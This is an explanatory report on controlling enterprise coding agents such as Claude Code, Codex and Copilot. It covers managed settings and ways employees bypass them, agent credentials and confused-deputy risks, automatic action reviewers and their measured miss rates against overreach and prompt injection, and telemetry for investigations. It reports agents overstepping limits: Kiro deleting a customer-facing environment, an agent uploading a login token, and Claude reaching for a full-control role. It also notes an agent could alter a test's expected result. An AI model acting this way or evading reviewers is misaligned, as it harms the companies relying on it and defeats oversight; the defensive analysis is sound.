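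Failing closed means that nobody under the strict setting can start Claude Code when Anthropic's server is unreachable. This matters less for companies that get the model from the same server, since the agent could not work without the model anyway. The loss is greater when the model is available but the settings fail to arrive, for instance because of a fault in the service that delivers them. A whole engineering department then loses working time, even though the policy would not have blocked anything in most of its sessions.

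That drawback is reasonable where only the server's policy keeps an agent away from live payments. A company that manages its laptops can reduce it by putting its essential rules on the device and letting the rest fail open. In Claude Code, the company must also turn on merging or repeat those rules on the server, or the server's policy will remove them when it arrives.

If a managed file on the device has invalid formatting, Claude Code refuses to start, even when another source has a good policy. If a single lock contains a value that Claude Code cannot read, recent versions assume the strictest value. If a deny list is unreadable, they also ignore the allow rules beside it, so that permissions never apply without their restrictions. Anthropic deliberately made some exceptions. Claude Code ignores an unreadable value for the minimum version or for the setting that stops it when the sandbox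 is unavailable, because a typo there could lock everyone out.

If the IT department makes the policy file readable only by the system administrator, perhaps to protect it, Claude Code cannot open the file, because it runs with the employee's permissions. If the company has no other managed policy, every session then starts without one. The status report and the diagnostic command show the failure, but the session still runs.

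### Old sessions and old versions

A policy can also take effect some time after it reaches a machine. Claude Code applies most changes to running sessions, but a new default model takes effect only at the next start, and Anthropic notes that a session left open for weeks can lag behind. In interactive sessions, a new hook from the server needs the employee's consent because it runs commands on their computer. If they refuse, Claude Code exits, so they cannot keep working under the old policy.

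Old software is a harder problem, because a version that does not recognise a setting cannot enforce it. When a company adds sandbox settings, GitHub blocks connections from versions of Copilot that are too old to apply them. Claude Code lets an administrator set a minimum version, which prevents older copies from starting but does not end sessions already running.

### Why Anthropic says this is not a security boundary

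Anthropic calls server-managed settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary". The server only delivers the policy. The program that enforces it runs on the employee's computer, so someone who controls that computer can interfere with the program.

On a computer that the company does not manage, an employee can bypass the company's Claude Code settings without special rights. Anthropic gives an example that could happen by accident. Claude Code can use models through other cloud companies, and an employee selects one by setting a variable in the command shell. Claude Code then skips the download of the company's settings. The company cannot correct the variable from the server, because the correction would have to arrive through the same download. An employee can also edit the saved copy of the policy, although the next successful download replaces it.

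Device management is more secure because the operating system protects the settings. Employees with administrator rights can still change them, so some companies have the management software restore them on a schedule. GitHub likewise accepts a Copilot policy file only if the system administrator's account owns it and other users cannot write to it.

A control on the vendor's side does not depend on the laptop. OpenAI lets a company switch off local use of Codex for its members, after which the service rejects their requests with an error. This stops both tampered and unmodified copies of Codex, but only for accounts in that workspace, and it is too coarse to stop one command or protect one file. Fine-grained rules need information from the employee's machine, such as which file a command is about to open. The most reliable protection for live payments is therefore outside the agent, on the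 payment provider's server, which can refuse a key that the engineer's computer has no reason to use.

Managed settings are still well suited to most employees, who will not look for a way around them, and to mistakes such as a model misreading a key's purpose. For employees who intend to misuse an agent, the company needs to limit their own access.

### Where the policy does not reach

Even if employees never change a setting, some of a company's sessions will fall outside its policy. In Claude Code, for example, this happens because each way of delivering the policy covers different places. In the table below, a Cowork session is a session for general work that an employee starts from Anthropic's desktop app and that runs on Claude Code. Claude Tag, another Anthropic product, runs sessions in the cloud.

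| Where the session runs | Settings from the company's Claude console | Settings on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's computer | Yes | Yes, subject to rank |
| Cloud session that Anthropic hosts | Yes | No |
| Cowork on the employee's computer | No | Yes |
| Cowork on Anthropic's machines | No | No |
| Claude Tag in Anthropic's cloud | No | No |
| Automated job with a key from the Claude developer console | No | Yes, if the company puts a file on that machine |

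No single route covers every row, so a company that uses cloud sessions and Cowork needs both routes. Two rows have neither. The company's rules about files and commands do not apply to Cowork sessions or Claude Tag, though Anthropic still applies the company's restrictions on plugin sources to Cowork sessions, and Claude Tag has its own administration page.

Companies can easily overlook agents that run in automated jobs. Many companies have a server that tests each proposed code change, and an agent there might repair failing tests without anyone present. Such a job often signs in with a key from Anthropic's developer console. Anthropic treats the console account and the company's Claude subscription as separate organisations, so the subscription's policy does not apply to the job. The unattended agent could then have the fewest restrictions. The company can fix this by giving the job a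 token from its subscription or by putting a policy file on the server.

GitHub has similar gaps. It says in its announcement for the cloud agent that its rule against skipping approval prompts applies only to clients that people use interactively. The registry of approved MCP servers does not apply to cloud agents. The lists of allowed and banned servers do, but they don't cover servers defined in a custom agent's profile in the project. According to GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises*, turning off Copilot's cloud agent does not turn off Claude or Codex on GitHub, because each has its own policy.

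VS Code can run the Copilot, Claude and Codex agents, each with its own scaffold, but Microsoft says only Copilot's scaffold can enforce Copilot's managed settings. VS Code therefore turns the Claude and Codex scaffolds off by default once a company deploys such settings. An administrator can turn them back on, but they then run without Copilot's managed permissions and sandbox. Employees can still pick a Claude or OpenAI model inside Copilot, because the restriction applies only to the scaffolds. An older scaffold built into VS Code, which Microsoft will remove by February 2027, also doesn't enforce the managed sandbox or some of the permission rules.

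Operating systems make a smaller difference, but the same settings can still protect Windows users less than others. On native Windows, a Codex requirement that forbids reading certain files covers only the agent's own file tools, so a shell command can still read those files. The sandbox in Copilot's command-line tool can stop programs from bypassing its network proxy on macOS and Linux, but on Windows it relies on programs to use the proxy.

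Claude Code's managed settings apply only to Claude Code, so they also don't stop an employee from installing another tool that the company never approved or opening an unapproved chatbot in a browser. IT Brew's *Employees know about company AI policies, but break them anyway* reports a survey by Neon Cyber of 227 US knowledge workers who use AI at work. Of these, 48.3% admitted to knowingly breaking a company AI policy, and 49.3% said they would use a tool before the company had approved it. Most respondents (63%) said that their company had a clear policy that they understood, so ignorance was not the main problem.

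Neon Cyber sells browser security, so it gains from a high number. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six or seven points either way, and the respondents were office workers in general. Engineers may behave better because the company gives them good tools, or worse because they can install anything. The survey also treats pasting a paragraph and pasting a customer list as the same offence. A company can still reasonably conclude that a written rule will not keep unapproved agents out, and that it needs another barrier, such as keeping live keys off engineers' laptops.

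### How OpenAI configures Codex for its own staff

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes the company's own arrangement, which uses all three delivery routes: requirements from the cloud, managed preferences on Macs, and local requirements files. OpenAI says the device routes let it keep a consistent baseline while it tests other configurations by team, user group or environment.

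The published samples show which choices OpenAI considers firm. One requirement limits Codex to the read-only and workspace-write modes, so no employee can give it full access. Another restricts web searches to OpenAI's stored copies of pages. The network policy approves some addresses, including OpenAI's own, and blocks pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text publicly. Unfamiliar addresses need approval. The sample of ordinary settings includes the automatic reviewer and a list of development folders that Codex may edit.

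OpenAI also requires employees to sign in to Codex through ChatGPT and into the company's workspace. The workspace's policies and logs therefore apply to all of their Codex use, which they would not if employees used personal accounts. Codex stores employees' credentials in the operating system's protected store.

OpenAI's sample rules let Codex run some commands outside the sandbox without approval. Codex can view pull requests, and it can inspect Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers, and read its logs. OpenAI treats these commands as low-risk because they change nothing, but logs can contain customer data. OpenAI runs the model that receives its logs, while a payment company that copied the rule would send its logs to an outside provider.

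OpenAI's account is a useful example of how the pieces fit together, but it is weaker evidence that they work. The company sells Codex and gives no figures for how many sessions the policy covers, how often it blocks an action or how many employees have exceptions.

### One policy for everyone or one for each team

GitHub argues for uniform rules in its announcement for the Copilot app and cloud agent: "Your governance is only as strong as its least-covered surface." Someone using a client outside the policy can install a plugin that nobody has checked. The argument is strongest for resources that many agents can reach. If ten teams can read the live payment key, strict rules for nine of them do not protect it. Uniform rules are also easier to check, because an administrator who knows the policy knows what applies to any session.

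The argument is weaker for risks that stay within a team. Engineers who build the company's public website and have no access to payments do not endanger payments by running agents with fewer approvals. A policy strict enough for the payments team would slow them down without any benefit. Mark St. John, a co-founder of Neon Cyber, told IT Brew that blocking AI tools creates friction and that employees respond by finding alternatives. He has a commercial interest, but the concern is plausible, and an employee who switches to an unapproved tool is working outside all of the company's rules.

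Risk also varies by machine. Codex lets a company require read-only mode on laptops and permit edits on development servers, which it recognises by name. OpenAI warns that a matching name does not prove a machine's identity, so this feature is more useful for convenience than for protection.

A company can sensibly set the same rules for everyone on shared resources and irreversible actions, such as live credentials, customer data and the public release of software. Teams can then decide how often an agent asks for approval, which model it uses and which plugins it has. GitHub's *Enterprise team specialization for managed settings* (2026) describes a design that supports much of this. Teams can change only the settings keys that the company has opened, and they can add their own plugins while the company's stay in place.

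Rules on team exceptions can change quickly. In August, GitHub suggested letting a team of "AI Pioneers" skip approval prompts while other teams could not. Its current reference says that a team can no longer lift the ban on skipping prompts once any source has set it. If a company had planned on the exception, the ban would now apply to its AI Pioneers too.

Exceptions can also conflict when someone belongs to several teams. For settings that the company lets teams change, Copilot applies the least restrictive value set by any of the person's teams, while Codex applies the policy of whichever group comes first. An engineer who works on payments and also joins a team that tests new agents could bring that team's looser settings to the payments code, because the settings apply to the person rather than the project.

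## Whose authority the agent acts with, and who approves its actions

When Claude Code or Codex sends a request to a payment provider, the request carries a credential, which is a key or token that proves who sent it. The provider's server does whatever the credential permits, because it doesn't receive the company's settings for the agent. An organisation therefore has to decide which credentials an agent carries, as well as which commands it may run. It also has to decide who approves the actions that its rules leave open, a job that employees used to do and that a second model now often does.

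### Three ways to give an agent access

In the simplest arrangement, the agent uses the employee's existing logins to the code repository, the cloud account and the database. This needs no setup, but it gives the agent every permission the employee has collected over the years, most of which are irrelevant to a task such as fixing a failing test. The servers' logs also show only the employee's name, so an investigator cannot tell from them whether the employee or the agent deleted a table.

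A company can instead give the agent its own identity, with a separate account and permissions. The agent's actions then appear in the logs under its own name, and the company can suspend it without locking out the engineer. But if several people share the agent, its account needs enough access for all of their tasks. Suppose the payments team's agent is allowed to read every team's error logs. A contractor who isn't allowed to read them can ask the agent to do it, and the server will grant the request because the agent's account has permission. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

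Under the third arrangement, the agent carries both identities, and the server allows an action only if both the employee and the agent have permission to take it. The table shows this for the payment case, using invented permissions.

| Action | Engineer | Agent | Both identities together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the retry code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Charge a card on the test server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
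| Charge a card on the live system | Yes | No | No |
| Read other teams' error logs | No | Yes | No |

If the agent can do only what both it and the engineer are permitted to do, it cannot use the engineer's login to make the live charge or use its own access to show the engineer the other teams' logs.

Each request has to carry both identities. If the agent holds the engineer's token and its own separately and can choose which to send, it can do anything that either token permits. This is the union, E ∪ A, which permits all four actions in the table. Many older servers recognise only one user per request, so a company needs a gateway in front of the server to compare the two sets of permissions, or it has to settle for an agent account with very few permissions.

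Even a correct intersection of the engineer's and the agent's permissions doesn't account for the purpose of an edit. Both are allowed to edit the payment test, so the agent can still change the expected number of charges from one to two.

### The AWS interruption of December 2025

An interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, shows what can happen when an agent works with an engineer's permissions. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times's reporting on it. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers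 also did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

Amazon disputed this in a post called *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon said the event affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It calls the interruption brief but gives no duration. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The newspaper reported a second incident involving another Amazon tool, but Amazon says the claim that the second incident affected AWS is entirely false.

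The two sides disagree more about who was to blame than about what happened in December. In both accounts, an engineer had too much access and the agent could use it. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have done the same damage, and it says it has seen no evidence that AI tools make mistakes more often. But an engineer may hold excessive permissions for years without using them, while an agent may use any of them to finish its task. A separate account for the agent, without permission to delete the environment, would have prevented the interruption even with the engineer's role misconfigured.

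Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems that customers rely on. But the company told Fortune (2026) in March that its junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

### Credentials that expire or stay hidden

A stolen or misplaced credential does less harm if it soon stops working. In the payment case, the company's login service could issue a new token for each session. The token would name the engineer and the agent, permit charges on the test server only, and expire after 15 minutes. If the agent printed it in an error message, anyone who found it an hour later could not use it. Anthropic reports that an agent once uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. Some tokens of this type remain valid for months.

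Token expiry does little to stop an agent that is already doing the wrong thing, because the agent can delete a database in seconds. Long tasks also need new tokens, and if the scaffold renews them automatically, an agent that has followed planted instructions keeps its access until the session ends.

An agent may also obtain credentials that nobody meant to give it. Rented cloud machines often supply a credential to any program that requests one from a fixed internal address. Anthropic says Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocks such requests until the reviewer's settings name the identity that the task should use. The agent can also hand out too much access. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account, but the reviewer stopped it.

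A stronger measure is to keep the credential away from the agent altogether. The agent sends its request without the credential to a proxy, which adds the credential, forwards the request and returns only the reply. Unlike Claude Code's sandbox proxy, this proxy must read and alter each request. Because the credential never enters the prompt, the agent cannot pass it to the model's provider or post it on a website.

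The agent can still use the key, though. Suppose planted instructions in a package's documentation tell it to refund every payment from the past week. The agent sends the refund requests, and the proxy attaches the key as it would for a test charge. The proxy is now the confused deputy, and the attacker never needed to see the key. To prevent this, the proxy has to check what each request would do, not just whether it is addressed to the payment provider. For instance, it could accept test charges and refuse refunds.

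### Whether approving each action keeps a person in control

An agent's credentials limit what it can do, but they still permit many harmful actions. The traditional safeguard is to require the employee's approval before the agent takes a risky action. The employee knows what they wanted, can notice when a command goes beyond it, and is answerable for the result. But approval keeps the agent under human control only if the employee reads the request, understands it and has time to consider it.

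Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode, and the company later put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Anthropic published better evidence of carelessness when it made auto mode the default. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

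The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so engineers at a payment company would probably catch more dangerous commands. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was about to replace the prompts. Still, engineers who caught three times as many as these testers did would approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

Even an employee who reads the request carefully may not understand it. In the payment case, the prompt would show an ordinary test command but not the live key, so the engineer would have to remember what payments.env contains. Employees know even less when they work on unfamiliar code. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that with a library they had never used, "I usually will have to trust the model".

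Reviewers have little time for each request because there are so many. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions by its own staff's agents. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed a decision. Under manual approval, each of those 720 would have interrupted someone. People who face this many interruptions find ways to avoid them. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets an agent run almost anything. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission prompts. A company that requires approval for everything may get less real review than one that requires it rarely.

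People do seem to examine larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject some plans over taste rather than safety, but the rejections suggest that they read the plans. Approving a plan cannot replace control over actions, because the agent may not follow the plan. Yet several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done.

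An employee could also skip the approval prompts and watch the agent work. The interviews, from July and August 2025, suggest that this is rare even among experienced users. Most of the 17 developers never looked at the agent's reasoning, and those who did mostly skimmed it. The researchers think this was because developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards. One participant also found that a redirected agent did not get back on track, and preferred to stop it and start again with a better prompt. Agents can now work for hours on a large task, so task size is less of a reason not to watch, but few people will watch a screen for that long.

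### How automatic reviewers decide

The automatic reviewers in Codex and Claude Code differ in which actions reach them and in what information they receive.

Codex sends a request to its reviewer, a separate agent, only when an action would cross the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript, which includes the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, its tool calls and their results. The reviewer does not receive Codex's hidden reasoning. It can inspect files to find missing information, though it rarely does.

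The reviewer then judges how risky the action is and whether the user authorised it. According to OpenAI, low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy permits them. High-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user and must not match a deny rule. The reviewer always refuses critical-risk actions.

Claude Code can read, search and edit inside the project folder without review. Shell commands, web requests, edits elsewhere and new subagents go to the reviewer, unless a permission rule already allows or blocks them. The reviewer first decides only whether to allow or block the action, erring towards blocking. If the decision is to block, it examines the same material again with step-by-step reasoning, which clears most of the false alarms.

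Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls from what the reviewer reads. Otherwise the agent could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action, and hostile text from a web page could mislead the reviewer as well as the agent. A separate check scans tool results for such text and adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The reviewer became worse at catching overreach when Anthropic included the messages and results. Given only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some additional facts, such as whether a code upload would go to a public project, and the reviewer also reads CLAUDE.md.

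These designs could lead to different decisions in the payment case. Suppose a comment in payments.env marks the key as live, and the agent runs the last part of the test with that key. In Codex, the test would try to reach a blocked address, and the reviewer would probably have the comment in its transcript because the agent's search had printed it. There would be no review if the company already let sandboxed commands reach that address. In Claude Code, the reviewer would not have the comment. It might not receive the command either, because a narrow rule that allows the test command still applies in auto mode. An administrator can send all shell commands to the reviewer regardless of allow rules, but each command then waits for a decision.

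Subagents need an additional check because they receive their tasks from the main agent. In the subagent's session, the task looks like an instruction from the user, so everything the main agent asked for would seem authorised to a reviewer that reads only that session. Claude Code therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, and reviews the subagent's actions again before the main agent gets the result.

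After a refusal, Codex and Claude Code both give the agent a reason and tell it not to seek the same outcome by another route. In OpenAI's sample, the reviewer refused 7 of the 720 requests. The agent then found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. Claude Code hands over to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running without an interface for asking anyone, it stops instead. In both products, an action does not run if the reviewer cannot produce a usable answer.

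### How often the reviewers are wrong

The table combines results that Anthropic and OpenAI published about their own reviewers. The companies used different test cases, so readers cannot use the figures to rank the two products.

| Reviewer | What the company tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of overreach | Missed 17% |
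| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| Codex | Real requests to leave the sandbox at OpenAI | Approved 99.1% |
| Codex | Synthetic cases of overreach | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | Missed 0.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most informative figure because it comes from real sessions, but it is based on only about nine missed actions out of 52. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, and overreach that nobody noticed may be harder to detect.

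In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic could have had fewer misses but more interruptions by using only the quick first pass, which missed 6.6% of the overreach cases and blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. An employer with live payments to protect might have preferred that option.

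The 0.7% miss rate for Codex's reviewer covers only attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues include destructive deletions and tampering, the rate rises to 9.8%. They say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. Their own testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI does not present the reviewer as protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

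In the experiment with paid testers, Claude Code's reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only six that the reviewer allowed, and 110 got past both. This is strong evidence that the reviewer is better than a tired person at recognising an obviously dangerous command. Most of the reviewer's misses in the earlier test involved consent, and this experiment doesn't show that it can judge consent.

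Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The harm was also graded by a model.

A prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs is even harder to interpret. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models with no reviewer, so the test shows much more about the models than about what Claude Code's reviewer adds. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was 19.03% with full access, so Codex's reviewer and sandbox together probably prevented many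 attacks. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

There is less work by outsiders. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that Anthropic engaged, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, the reviewer missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the reviewer missed most of the risky actions.

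### How an organisation adjusts the reviewer

Both reviewers apply policies written in ordinary language, and a company can write part of them. In Codex, an administrator can require automatic review for everyone and replace the policy's section about the company's environment. An example policy from OpenAI lists trusted internal systems and requires the reviewer to refuse actions that expose credentials to untrusted destinations.

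Claude Code's reviewer initially trusts only the working folder and the project's own remote copies, so it may block an upload to the company's own storage. Anthropic recommends that most companies change only the description of what to trust, but a company can also add its own rules. A hard-deny rule blocks an action even if the user asks for it. A soft-deny rule blocks it unless an allow entry makes an exception or the user has requested that exact action. For example, a request to "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the branch's shared history, but a request to "clean up the repo" does not.

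Employees can add their own entries but cannot remove the company's. However, an employee's allow entry can override a company soft-deny rule. If the payment company wrote its ban on live charges as a soft-deny rule, an engineer could get around it by adding an exception or asking the agent to make the charge. The ban should therefore be a hard-deny rule. If a command pattern can express the ban, a managed permission rule is even better, because it applies before the reviewer is involved and does not depend on a model's judgement.

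An administrator can also weaken the reviewer while trying to strengthen it. A custom hard-deny list replaces the built-in rules, including Anthropic's rule against sending data out, unless the list includes a marker that keeps them. Vendors also change their defaults. Anthropic's original list of blocked actions included uploading changes directly to a project's main branch, but according to its current documentation, this is allowed by default. A company that cares about such an action should write its own rule for it.

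Organisations can still require a person to approve some actions. An ask rule makes Claude Code wait for the employee's approval even in auto mode, but a rule for `git push` misses slightly different forms of the same command, and Anthropic suggests a hook for closer checks. Administrators can also turn auto mode off. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The evidence on fatigue suggests keeping approval requests few, and the AWS incident is a reason to send the most serious ones to someone other than the employee who started the session.

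### Approving the finished change

Many companies already have such a second person, the colleague who has to approve each pull request. Agents make that job harder. The developers in the interview study said that agents produce a lot of code, which they understood less well than code they had written themselves. After each correction they felt they had to read everything again, because the agent might have changed something else. One participant read and approved every line in serious projects, while others let agents work freely on prototypes. A company would want every line of the payments code read and approved, but this takes time that the agent was supposed to save.

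The account an agent uses can determine whether a second person has to review its work. Suppose a company forbids authors to approve their own changes. If the agent submits a repair under the login of the engineer who started the session, that engineer cannot approve it. If the agent uses its own account, the engineer may count as an independent reviewer, and nobody else has to look. A company that gives agents their own accounts should therefore require approval from someone other than the person who started the session.

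The approver may also be a model. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option, off by default, that counts Copilot's approval towards the number of approvals a project requires. Later changes to the code cancel Copilot's approval, as they would cancel a person's. If a project requires only one approval, a coding agent could write a change and Copilot could approve it before anyone had read it. A company that turns the option on can require two approvals for its payments code, so that at least one must come from a person.

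## What the record of an agent's work shows, and what it reveals about the employee

A pull request shows what changed in the code, but not what else the agent did. Suppose that two weeks after the payment repair, the security team finds that someone tried to reach the live payment system from the engineer's laptop. The team needs to know whether the agent did this and, if so, at whose request.

OpenAI explains that ordinary security logs mostly record what happened, such as a process starting, a file changing or a program attempting a network connection. They rarely show why, because the engineer, a build script and an agent can all start the same test program under the same login. The scaffold can add that context through telemetry, which is data that software sends out about its own operation. An agent's telemetry can include the request, the approval, the tool call and its result.

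### The payment session as a series of events

Claude Code exports telemetry through OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many logging products accept. The most useful records for an investigation are events, each describing one occurrence, such as a prompt or a finished tool call. All events that follow from a prompt carry the same identifier, `prompt.id`, until the user enters another prompt.

The table is an invented, shortened log of the payment session, using event types from Anthropic's *Monitoring*. All the rows share one `prompt.id`.

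| Time | Event | Exported by default | Added by optional settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | `user_prompt` | 34 characters | "Fix the failing payment retry test" |
| 10:02:15 | `tool_decision` | Shell, accepted, source "config" | The test command |
| 10:02:18 | `tool_result` | Shell, failed after 3 seconds | The command and the error message |
| 10:02:41 | `tool_decision` | Shell, accepted, source "user_temporary" | The installation command |
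| 10:02:52 | `tool_result` | Shell, succeeded after 11 seconds | The installation command |
| 10:03:20 | `tool_result` | Edit, succeeded | The path of the retry code |
| 10:03:27 | `tool_result` | Shell, failed after 6 seconds | The test command and the error message |
| 10:03:40 | `tool_result` | Search, succeeded, 2,140 bytes returned | The provider's name, as the search term |
| 10:04:05 | `assistant_response` | 212 characters | The agent's report |

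When the engineer replies with a test key, a new `prompt.id` begins, but the session identifier stays the same. An investigator who filters only by the first `prompt.id` would miss the rest of the session.

The source "user_temporary" means that the engineer approved the installation once. The source "config" is less informative because it covers allow rules, the company's policy and the current permission mode, and the event does not record which one applied. For Cowork, Anthropic has added a field with the automatic reviewer's verdict, so an investigator can distinguish the reviewer's approvals from approvals by a rule.

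The search at 10:03:40 found payments.env, but the file's name is not in the log. Even with the optional settings, this event contains only the search term and the size of the result. An investigator could not tell from these events that the agent had received the location of a live key, and perhaps the key itself.

### Metrics, events and distributed traces

Metrics are running totals of things such as sessions, tokens (the units of text that a model processes), costs, commits (saved sets of code changes) and changed lines. They can show that the payments team's spending doubled last week, but not which request caused the increase, because Claude Code leaves `prompt.id` out of them. This identifier has a new value for every prompt, so including it would create too many separate series to store.

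Events are better for questions about a particular action, such as whose session ran a command, whether a hook or a person decided on it, and when someone switched to the mode that skips permission prompts. Security staff can collect them in a SIEM, a system for searching logs and setting alerts. Claude Code supplies only the events, so the company has to write its own detection rules.

A distributed trace shows how the steps after one prompt fit together, rather than covering a whole session. Each step is recorded as a timed "span" inside the step that caused it. If the agent gives a search to a subagent, the subagent's calls appear inside the call that started it. Separate spans show how long a command waited for permission and how long it ran. Commands also inherit the trace's identifier, so a test program that produces its own spans could add its connection to a payment provider to the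 same trace.

According to Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*, traces give the most detailed view of a run. But tracing is still in beta and its field names may change, so a detection rule that depends on them could stop working after an update.

### What the default settings leave out

Claude Code sends the company no telemetry until someone turns it on. Even then, events contain a prompt's length but not its text, and a tool's name but not the command. A harmless test and a command that deletes the payments database could therefore produce the same event, showing only that the shell tool ran successfully for four seconds. MCP tools that employees configure themselves all appear under one generic name.

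A monitor with only this data can detect that a session ran 300 commands at night or that an employee refused an action. It can't determine what the commands did, and it can't compare them with the intended task because it has no description of the task. Traces contain slightly more by default, since recent versions assign the first program in a shell command to one of a fixed set of categories, such as package managers.

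Anthropic offers several settings that add content to the record. One adds the text of prompts and, unless the administrator separately turns this off, the agent's replies. Another adds commands, file paths, search terms and the names of MCP tools. A third adds what tools returned, but only in distributed traces and up to a size limit. The most extensive setting records every request to the model with the whole conversation so far, although Claude Code removes the model's extended thinking.

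For most companies, the setting that records commands and file paths is the most valuable, because without it security staff can't tell an installation from a deletion. In the payment case, the record would still not show the live key, because the test command does not contain it.

Fuller logs can also leak secrets. If the engineer pastes a test key into a prompt, the key enters the log. Claude Code exports shell commands in full, and Anthropic advises companies to filter out sensitive values. A company that cannot do this reliably should protect the log as carefully as it protects the credentials.

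### Where the records go and what they can prove

If an administrator sets the address of the company's log collector in managed settings, Claude Code removes any conflicting address that a developer has set. A developer can still turn off a type of telemetry unless the administrator also sets the switches for metrics, events and traces.

Codex controls telemetry less strictly by default, because administrators configure it in a defaults file that employees can change. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) suggests adding a hook through the requirements file.

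Even with every setting locked, someone who controls the computer could run an altered scaffold that sends false events or none. Events can also be lost by accident, because Claude Code normally sends them every five seconds and any still unsent are lost if the process is killed. A gap in the log is therefore weak evidence that the agent did nothing.

According to Anthropic, the scaffold also keeps plain-text session transcripts on the employee's machine, for 30 days by default. They help reconstruct an honest mistake, but the employee can normally edit them, and so can an agent running outside the sandbox with the employee's access.

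A record on the vendor's server is harder to alter afterwards than one on the employee's device. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes a Compliance API that lets companies download transcripts, which Anthropic assembles from the requests that reach its servers. But Anthropic warns that these transcripts show "not what occurred on the device". An altered scaffold could send a false tool result, and Anthropic's server would store it as received. Anthropic does mark any reply that the client presents as earlier output from Claude but that Anthropic cannot match to a reply it captured.

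OpenAI has a similar service, and its *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* describes the exported log files as immutable. Immutability protects the entries against later editing but doesn't ensure that they were accurate when recorded.

Independent records can fill some of the gaps. The next table covers a case in which the agent did run the test with the live key, the company exports prompts and commands, and the sandbox's proxy refused the connection.

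| Step | Agent's events | Operating system | Network proxy | Code host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer asks for the repair | Text of the request | – | – | – |
| Agent runs the test | Command and outcome | Program started | – | – |
| Test program opens payments.env | – | File opened, if the company logs reads | – | – |
| Test program contacts the live system | Failed test command | Connection attempted | Address and refusal | – |
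| Agent submits the repair | Command | Program started | Connection to the code host | Account, time and exact change |

The proxy's record is the best evidence that the laptop tried to reach the live system, but only the agent's events connect the attempt to a request. Investigators usually have to match these records by machine and time, because they rarely share an identifier. The code host's records are easier to match if the company has turned on command details, because Claude Code then records the identifier of each commit the agent makes, and the same identifier appears on the code host. The code host also keeps the exact edit, so an investigator can see whether the agent changed the expected number of charges in the test.

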